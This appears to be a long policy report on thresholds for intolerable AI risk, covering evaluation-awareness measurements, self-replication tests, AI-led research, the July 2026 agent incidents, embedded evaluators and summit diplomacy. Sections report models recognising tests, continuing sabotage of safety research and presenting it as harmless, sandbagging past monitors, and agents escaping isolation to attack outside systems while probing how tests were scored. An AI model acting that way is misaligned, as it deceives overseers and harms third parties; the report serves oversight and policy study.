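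The number of examples matters too. With only 20, a model that was guessing would score 60% or more about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling a model that is right 60% of the time from one that is guessing, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 200. But that is easier than showing which side of the 60% limit a model is on. With 200 examples and 95% confidence, the possible scores mean roughly this:

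| Score | What a tester can conclude |
|---|---|
| 53% or less | The model's true rate is below 60% |
| 54% to 56% | The model may be guessing or may be over the limit |
| 57% to 66% | The model is better than guessing, but may be on either side of the limit |
| 67% or more | The model's true rate is above 60% |

A model that only guessed would score above 53% nearly a fifth of the time, so a developer that had to prove its model was under the limit would sometimes need a larger test. The rule doesn't specify whether the developer or the regulator has to prove its case.

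Raman and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem. A model that could recognise tests might hide this ability too, and keep scoring 50% however capable it became. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can recognise tests, but a low score is weak evidence that it can't. They call the 60% figure preliminary and suggest that regulators treat it as an illustration and rely mainly on the broader deception threshold.

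### What measurements of evaluation awareness show

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, the model answered up to five questions about whether it was looking at a test. Some questions worked better for some models than for others, so the researchers used a sample of the records to choose the best set for each model.

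The twelve models had AUROC scores between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. In each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest model scored highest.

The 60% rule uses the share of correct answers rather than AUROC, but a model's AUROC sets a minimum for that share. With equal numbers of tests and real records, and the best cut-off between them, a model with an AUROC of 0.76 must classify at least 65% correctly. At 0.89, the minimum is about 76%. All twelve models therefore appear to be over Berkeley's limit. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark in which the best of nine models reached 0.83, so the first models probably crossed the limit in the year Berkeley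 proposed it, if not before.

These results may not carry over to the 60% rule, because the models judged written records after a direct question, whereas the rule concerns a model's awareness of its own situation. Li and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, provided the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The real-use records came from public sources and may differ from a company's actual traffic. The identity of the model that wrote a record accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, so the judging models may have been responding partly to writing style.

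AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026) also supports this conclusion. AISI built 297 scenarios in which a model worked as a research agent inside an AI company. When asked, every model it tested could reliably distinguish these scenarios from real use.

### Whether models deceive their evaluators

A model can recognise a test without cheating on it, and the evidence on the broader deception threshold is mixed. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, models recognised that they were being tested and acted differently. When researchers instructed models to underperform, some did so subtly enough that automated monitoring missed it.

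In the 2026 scenarios, AISI found no model that started sabotaging safety research on its own. It also showed models a task history in which sabotage had already started, to see whether they would continue it. Claude Mythos Preview (7% of the time), Sonnet 4.6 (4%) and Opus 4.6 (3%) sometimes did, but Opus 4.7 never did. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, contradicting its own reasoning. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did this in 5% to 8% of cases.

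Whether any model has crossed the deception threshold depends on what "capable" means. If it means able to deceive evaluators when instructed to, some models have at least come close. If it means deceiving them persistently and on the model's own initiative, there is no public evidence that any model has crossed the threshold. But the models in these tests could tell that they were being tested, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring.

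### Self-replication

AISI uses RepliBench to test the skills a model would need to replicate itself, such as passing identity checks and buying computing power. On 11 of the RepliBench tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, AISI reported.

The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Models did best at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep access to them. A model that succeeded 60% of the time at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI says a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that can do them all might still fail at the whole process.

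The test results provide little evidence about whether models are inclined to replicate themselves. AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

On this evidence, models had probably not crossed Berkeley's self-replication threshold by summer 2025. The Shanghai laboratory's July 2025 tests put some reasoning models in the yellow zone, which was also a warning rather than a crossing. It is unclear whether models have crossed Berkeley's threshold since then, because they have improved a great deal and AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 contains no newer self-replication result. If self-replication is a reason to stop development, more than a year is too long between published measurements.

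### AI-led research

The threshold for open-ended machine-learning work looks easier to judge, because companies have published figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

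Outside evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Berkeley's threshold, however, requires only open-ended tasks that would contribute to critical steps in improving a model, not good independent research. If Anthropic's figure is even roughly right, its models have very probably crossed that threshold. Crossing it still falls some way short of the recursive self-improvement that campaigners want governments to restrict, because a company can give a quarter of its research to AI without each generation of models speeding up the next.

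### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

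The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. This was not a lasting loss of control, because people could still stop the agents, but for about a week they didn't know they needed to.

Other incidents came to light at about the same time. Anthropic reported four in which a configuration mistake gave Claude access to the open internet during hacking tests, although Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and found that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI wrote that it could not yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real (quoted in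 Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*).

These incidents show that evaluation awareness can mislead testers in two ways. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and a model that mistakes real use for a test may do real damage because it expects no consequences. The 60% rule covers only the first danger, since a model that always mistook real use for a test would score poorly on awareness but could still be dangerous.

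The incidents also weaken two of the reasons for leaving loss of control out of the thresholds. Analysts now have a few near misses to count. They can also begin to estimate frequency, because Anthropic found no other case of similar severity after its scan flagged 9.2 million records for closer review. The estimate would be poor, though, because the same partner built the tests that produced all four incidents, and a different configuration might have prevented them all.

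Researchers can also measure inclination to some extent. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. Nobody had asked the models to attack those targets. A simulation can't prove what a model would do in reality, but a rise that large between two models is worth acting on.

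### What the crossed limits imply

AI models now appear to have crossed at least two of Berkeley's limits. At least one company's models appear to have crossed the machine-learning threshold, and every model that Li and colleagues tested appears to have crossed the 60% rule. Under that rule, developers should have stopped scaling the tested models unless they had strong evidence of alignment. Crossing these limits could mean that the models pose intolerable risks or that Berkeley set the limits too low.

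The limit for machine-learning research was probably too low to justify a stop. Contributing to one critical step is a sensible early warning, like a yellow line in the Shanghai framework, but a red line would need to be based on how much AI is speeding up progress. A developer could measure this by comparing how long its teams take to make a given improvement with and without AI, though it would need a baseline from before AI did much of the work.

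The 60% rule is harder to dismiss, because a model that can recognise a test might behave differently in it. That concern holds even though models may recognise tests partly because the tests are artificial, and a score above 60% doesn't show any intention to deceive. Raising the limit to 90% after models have crossed it would only delay the problem, and setting limits in advance was meant to prevent such changes.

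The rule would work better as a limit on what counts as evidence. Above 60%, a developer could no longer rely on a model's good behaviour in tests to show that the model was below other thresholds, and would need other evidence, such as monitoring of real use or studies of the model's internal workings. The exception for "strong evidence of alignment" would also have to require such evidence, since good test results can't show that test results are trustworthy.

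Regulators could also apply the rule to each test. Li and colleagues want developers to report, alongside the results, how easily models recognise a test, and their method can measure this for individual tests. If a model recognised one biological test 95% of the time and another 55% of the time, a low score on the second would be better evidence that the model was safe.

The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit any of Berkeley's autonomy thresholds, so they wouldn't have stopped it. The agents didn't need to replicate or improve themselves to get out of the test. A limit on conduct would cover such cases. If a developer's agents acted against outsiders without authorisation, the developer would have to stop similar runs until it knew why. This rule would apply only after agents had already done so, so it couldn't replace limits on capability. But a regulator could enforce it without establishing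 whether the agents meant any harm or thought they were in a test.

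## Who should set the thresholds and who should check them

Putting a threshold into practice involves four jobs: choosing the tolerable level of risk, turning it into tests, running the tests, and deciding what happens when a model fails. Choosing the level is a value judgement about how much danger other people should have to live with. Designing and running tests takes technical skill and access to the model. Responding to a failure takes power over the developer, usually legal power.

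Whoever does one of these jobs can undermine the others. If a government sets the tolerance but lets the developer build the risk model, the developer can loosen the limit by assuming fewer attacks. A strict test also achieves little if the developer can release a model that fails it.

### Whom the proposals put in charge

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, and suggest that they could consult the public, as US nuclear regulators did in 1983. Companies, however, would only have to take these thresholds into account. They would also do most of the remaining work, though regulators or outside assessors could check their risk estimates.

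Raman and colleagues want regulators to set the thresholds after consulting companies, researchers and civil society. They propose an "affirmative safety approach", in which the developer would have to show that its model is safe, for instance with a safety case. By that standard, a developer whose uplift trial was inconclusive would have to hold the model back until a larger trial gave a clear result.

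SaferAI's framework leaves most of the work to the developer, including setting the risk tolerance. But the tolerance is supposed to be the level of risk that society will accept, so a company that sets it alone is guessing what that level is. Shanghai AI Laboratory set its own thresholds and tested other developers' models against them, but could not decide what would happen if a model crossed one.

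The September 2026 campaign statement from AI Safety Connect and its co-signatories separates the roles of setting and checking the threshold most clearly. Governments would set it, an independent authority would enforce it, and auditors would choose the tests. This arrangement has the fewest conflicts of interest, but it needs the most new institutions, as well as enough auditors with skills that are now found mostly inside the AI companies.

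### What experts said about outside thresholds

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to rate 27 safety measures, and 76 replied. Their fields were AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. They rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons and other threats to public health and safety, and harmful bias. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

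One measure was "intolerable risk thresholds". A third party, such as a regulator or standards organisation, would set limits on risk or capability, and companies would prepare to halt development and deployment immediately if a model crossed one. Between 51% and 78% of respondents agreed that this would be effective, depending on the kind of risk, and 97% considered it technically feasible.

The survey did not ask whether third parties or companies should set the thresholds. None of its 27 measures involved thresholds that companies set for themselves, so these figures cannot show a preference between the two. The measure with third-party thresholds also included an immediate halt, and it is unclear which part persuaded respondents. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it.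 This removes one of the main objections to regulators, that they may not know enough to do the job.

The 97% is weaker evidence than it looks. It appears to count everyone who didn't mark the measure "not feasible", an option respondents could choose instead of rating it. All 27 measures scored at least 91%, so the figure does little to distinguish thresholds from the rest. Only about six respondents worked in industry, where people would know most about the practical difficulties of a halt. Uuk worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

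Between 62% and 87% of the surveyed experts agreed that outside audits before release would be effective, and between 63% and 83% said the same of outside reviews of a company's testing. The experts seem to have been slightly more confident about outsiders checking models than about outsiders setting limits, but the ranges overlap and the sample is small.

### Companies, regulators, international bodies and the public

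Companies know their own models best. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders find it hard to judge how quickly AI is advancing because most research happens inside the leading developers (his post appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Companies can also act fastest, since a developer can replace an obsolete test in weeks while a legislature may need years. The main weakness of letting companies set thresholds is that a company profits from a release but would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, and it can loosen a limit that it set itself.

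Limits agreed across the industry would reduce developers' fear of losing ground to rivals, but agreeing on them could conflict with competition law. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow waiver of that law so that leading developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" and warned of "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He was concerned that cooperation would entrench the few companies already in the lead. Elon Musk proposed that competitors test each other's models. Competitors would have the skill to do this and little reason to be lenient, but they might be unfair and would learn each other's secrets.

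National regulators answer to elected governments and can fine a company or ban a product, so they have the strongest claim to choose the tolerable level of risk and decide what follows a breach. Their main weakness is that they lack detailed knowledge of the models and can get it only if developers, and sometimes other governments, cooperate. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that, until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked US developers from giving the UK's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing. A British threshold would have been very hard to check during that time.

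There is a good case for an international body to set the thresholds, because an epidemic or a computer worm would spread beyond the country that approved the model. A common limit would also give developers less reason to move to the most lenient country. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for a body that would set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. More than 20 national leaders had already proposed a UN-linked institution. But such a body would have only the powers that states gave it, and the states with the leading developers may not give it any. In 2025, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* described the campaign for red lines as unlikely to achieve much in practice, mostly because of American opposition.

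The people who would suffer from a disaster should also have a say in the thresholds, since few of them share in the profits and hardly any have agreed to the risk. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister ask for a trust fund so that poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups can take part in UN talks. More than seven in ten US voters in a Quinnipiac University poll preferred candidates who back stricter limits on AI, but that kind of public support doesn't help a regulator choose between a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in a million.

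None of these candidates is suited to all four jobs. A sensible division would have governments choose the tolerable level of risk after public consultation, coordinating with each other where they can. Technical bodies with access to company data would design the tests. Companies would run them, auditors would repeat the most important ones, and a regulator would respond to breaches under rules published in advance. Companies would lose the final say over the tolerable level and the response to breaches, because their conflict of interest matters most in those decisions and their technical knowledge matters least.

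### What the law requires

The EU has partly done this. Raman and colleagues quote the second draft of its code of practice, which required developers to state the conditions under which they would not proceed because their safeguards could not keep risk below an unacceptable level. The final code, from July 2025, keeps this approach. Signatories write their own acceptance criteria, which must include measurable risk tiers and a safety margin, and promise to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. They send their framework and a report on each model to the European AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for these models.

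Companies still choose their own thresholds and tests, but the AI Office, a public authority, reads their reasoning and can demand more information. This is an advance on the Seoul commitments, which did not require companies to submit their thresholds to anyone. The AI Office has no common limit to hold companies to, so it may find it easier to object to a missing explanation than to a threshold that is too high.

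California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework with their own thresholds. They must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to commission an audit. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can punish a developer and deter others, but it comes after the incident.

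In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations signed a letter to the US Senate. They asked Congress to have the government set binding standards, require independent audits and let states add their own rules.

Two weeks later, the White House and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed on a weaker accord. It endorses outside auditors but has no legal force, Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Committees within or alongside each company's board would oversee the auditors, according to Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026). Boards oversee financial auditors too, but the law requires financial audits and companies have to follow common accounting standards. AI auditors working under the accord would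 have neither a legal requirement nor common standards to support them.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company, ideally with the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

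A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive this kind of access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has much less freedom and needs approval to publish.

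OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangements at the two companies differ considerably:

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
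| SecureBio | Anthropic | The weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | OpenAI can withhold information and selects the staff it may interview |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results | Covers one training run |
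| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The time limits are also tight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that, in a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

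This falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied in the same article that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the pilot and the choice of evaluators, but agrees that the pilot does not meet the September pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

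Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule may do little harm for facts that leave a record, such as test results. But it could exclude much of what employees might reveal about pressure to release a model, because such pressure may never have been written down.

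Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of five qualified auditors independently has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If the company can consult them one after another and publish only a favourable report, its chance of getting one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Real auditors use similar methods and would often make the same mistakes, so the advantage of consulting several would be smaller. The current agreements also make it harder to hide an unfavourable result, because METR and Apollo can publish critical findings. Still, a regulator that assigned the auditor would remove the problem.

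Access is of limited use without enough people and time. The three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they wrote that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

### When the evaluator and the company disagree

Two METR reports from 5 November 2026 show that an outside evaluator can examine a developer's internal evidence but may be unable to publish much of it. The reports came from a review of Anthropic that began well before the September pledge. METR saw unpublished data, interviewed staff and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that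 METR had found most informative.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details would have shown other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument, because publishing the details could have increased the risk that METR was investigating, though without them the public has to trust METR.

An earlier METR review had much weaker formal protection, but Anthropic redacted nothing from it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. They had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they probably had fewer secrets to reveal. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but they may be able to publish less of it. Letting a regulator read the unredacted version would reduce this problem without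 revealing anything to competitors.

In its other November report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and thought Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. McCandlish said that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

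METR could therefore check the evidence and disagree in public, but Anthropic had written the threshold and would decide how to respond. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. One remedy would be to require a company to apply a threshold's safeguards whenever an evaluator with full access thinks its model has plausibly crossed that threshold. The safeguards would stay in place until a regulator had read the evidence and ruled otherwise. False alarms would sometimes make companies pay for safeguards that their models did not need.

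## What governments did with the proposals at Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

In the two and a half years after the Seoul summit, governments made some progress on how to test frontier AI but did not agree on how much danger to accept from it. Their joint texts from Paris in 2025 and 2026 contain no intolerable-risk threshold. In September 2026, 22 leaders called for a body that could bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds, but did not name any.

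### What citizens and experts asked for

Five organisations ran two public consultations for the Paris summit between September and December 2024, according to *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*. More than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts took part. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* lists five priorities from the consultations, including shared standards for safe AI. Under that heading, participants strongly supported "clear thresholds for oversight" and a public report card on whether AI companies keep their promises.

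A threshold for oversight is weaker than an intolerable-risk threshold, because crossing it might only lead to closer scrutiny of the model. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, asked for more than this. Its *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* urged countries to adopt interim risk thresholds, agree on what the terms meant and create national AI regulators. Interim thresholds were a sensible request, since governments could have revised them as the science improved.

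The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, had already begun to ask about thresholds in more detail. When it opened a public consultation in July 2024, in OECD's *Seeking your views*, it described countries and companies as "solidly committed to better understanding and defining risk thresholds". It also surveyed experts that autumn. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report that 166 of the 379 people invited took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are some of the average scores:

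| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Government authorities should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| A company should pause if its model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| A company should pause if its model crosses a capability threshold and it can't add adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
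| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Governments and companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

This survey asked who should set the limits, a question Uuk and colleagues had not included in theirs. Of the 98 statements, the experts disagreed most strongly with letting companies set the limits alone, although that is close to what the Seoul commitments allow. They preferred a panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected. Such a panel would have no power over developers, so a government would still have to adopt and enforce its limits.

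Pausing at a red line scored higher partly because the survey defined a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Anyone who accepts that such capabilities exist has little reason to oppose a pause.

Private-sector respondents were less enthusiastic about several of the ideas. GovAI's two-step method, in which risk thresholds determine capability thresholds, scored −0.08 with them and 0.70 with everyone else. Telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold scored 0.5 with them and 1.33 with everyone else. Only about 25 respondents said they worked in the private sector, so the exact gaps are unreliable. But it is plausible that they like these ideas less, because the private sector would have to do the calculations and report the results.

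The public consultation drew 45 participants, who cited GovAI's 2024 paper more often than any other source. Thirteen suggested thresholds based on the likelihood and severity of harm. One participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability", which is also GovAI's main reason for not using risk estimates to determine whether a model is released.

The survey is better evidence of what kind of threshold experts want than of whether they want thresholds. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and warn that the questions may have implied they were. Schuett had also co-written GovAI's proposal.

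When members of an OECD expert group saw the early results in November 2024, they suggested that a threshold may suit cases where risk rises substantially above a certain value, as with speed limits, but not every case, according to the meeting summary by the OECD (2025). The example arguably supports a different conclusion, because the danger of driving rises steadily with speed and doesn't jump at the legal limit. The limit works because police can measure speed easily and drivers know what the limit is. Measurement is harder for AI thresholds, and some members pointed to a large gap between what researchers can measure and what they would like to measure.

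The group also considered a 2025 project to look for AI red lines that were technically achievable and politically feasible. One member called the proposal timely but worried that bans could also block useful applications. The group settled on writing scenarios of AI's future instead.

### The Paris summit of February 2025

Ministers at Seoul had said they aimed to develop proposals on thresholds before the next summit. That summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from over 100 countries. Its statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, set no thresholds and mentioned the companies' Seoul promises only in passing. In the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, the signatories "commend" the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits but "note the voluntary commitments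 launched there", and in diplomatic language noting something does not mean supporting it.

China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, as techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* reports. That statement had almost nothing on thresholds. The earlier Seoul text did cover thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom supported it, but China did not.

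Experts discussed thresholds in Paris at a conference held alongside the summit. The OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute organised the session, which is described in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*. Participants came from SaferAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries. An OECD blog post about the session reports the common objection that AI is too new for numerical limits like aviation's. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Others warned against applying the same standard of evidence to every risk, because there is a long record of cybercrime but not of autonomous AI.

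After the session, the organisers listed open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. The Seoul ministers had left this out of their statement nine months earlier.

*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describes discussion of risk at the summit as "not so much deprioritised as excised". In hotels around Paris, companies presented the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul, while President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The article also describes discussion of harms that AI already causes as "notably muted", so the summit had not simply shifted its attention from distant risks to present ones.

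Three of the five proposals were also published too late for diplomats to work them into a text. The other two were the Beijing scientists' red lines and GovAI's method, and GovAI had deliberately proposed no figure. But governments could have adopted provisional limits of their own, as the Centre for Future Generations suggested, or at least set a new date for developing them.

### Why the emphasis changed

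According to CFG's *AI risk thresholds*, the French organisers chose the name AI Action Summit because they wanted more concrete steps than the earlier summits had produced. By that standard, thresholds should have been near the top of the agenda, as they were the most specific work that Seoul had left unfinished. In the summit statement, France and the other signatories instead prioritised advancing the public interest and narrowing digital divides, and they stressed that each country should own its strategy for adapting to AI.

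The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, had explained the political reasoning seven months earlier. Many countries were more worried about missing the benefits of AI than about its future risks, so France could attract more support with openness and innovation. France also had reasons to resist the agenda led by the United States and Britain, which treated AI mainly as a security problem. That agenda might concentrate AI development in a few countries and require others to accept security rules in return for access. Carnegie warned that France would need to convince others that it was not just protecting its own AI companies.

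A member of the Paris summit's steering committee confirms in Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit* that France chose to move away from the safety focus of the previous two summits. The committee took advice on five themes: public interest, future of work, trust and security, global governance, and innovation.

Carnegie's argument explains why a summit might spend less time on thresholds, but it is a weaker reason to drop them. Countries without frontier developers would arguably benefit most from a common limit, because they cannot regulate the developers on their own. But a limit could also restrict their access to useful models, so they would have good reason to insist on a say in setting it.

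India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. In a little over two years, the summits' titles had changed from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi. The companies' work on thresholds was also incomplete. By METR's count, only twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a safety policy as of December 2025.

When governments and companies returned to frontier risks in November 2026, they listed the earlier efforts they were building on, including the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting in Evian and a session of the UN Security Council. The list does not include the 2025 Paris summit or the New Delhi summit.

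### The leaders' call of September 2026

Thresholds reappeared in an intergovernmental text on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) begins with AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland head the list of 22 signatories, which also includes Finland's prime minister and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. The signatories represent 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or India.

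France was not on the list that Finland's president published that day, but other leaders could still endorse the call, so a later list could include France.

The leaders want companies to test models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. They call this testing "mandatory", but they address the request to companies, which can bind only themselves. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

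Using a threshold to call a meeting is a modest but useful idea. A false alarm would take up only a few days of officials' time, so they can set the threshold low and leave a wide margin of safety, as with the Shanghai framework's yellow lines. A threshold that stops a company from releasing a model has to be fairly accurate, because a false alarm could cost billions.

The trigger for a meeting still has to separate ordinary progress from something unusual. If states adopted UC Berkeley's 60% rule for evaluation awareness, the first meeting would be due immediately, because all twelve models that Li and colleagues tested appear to be over the threshold. Another meeting might follow each major release, and officials would soon send their deputies instead of attending themselves. A better trigger would be a capability that no model yet has, or an unexpectedly large jump in an existing one.

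The proposed institution would also need reports of models that had crossed a threshold. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and neither government signed the call. Unless those governments agreed to report, the institution might have to wait for a company to publish its results, and the model could already be in use by then. The leaders mention verification but do not specify who would have to open their systems to it.

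Unlike the Paris statement of 2025, the call treats safety and access as parts of the same problem. Its signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, and scientific expertise and trusted evaluation in every region. This addresses much of the concern Carnegie had described, and may help explain why countries as different as Kenya, Kazakhstan and Norway could sign the same text.

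### The Paris declaration of November 2026

Macron hosted another meeting on 9 November 2026, with many of the roughly 50 participants joining by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the host's version of the resulting declaration. The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They do not define a threshold or a red line, or promise to develop one.

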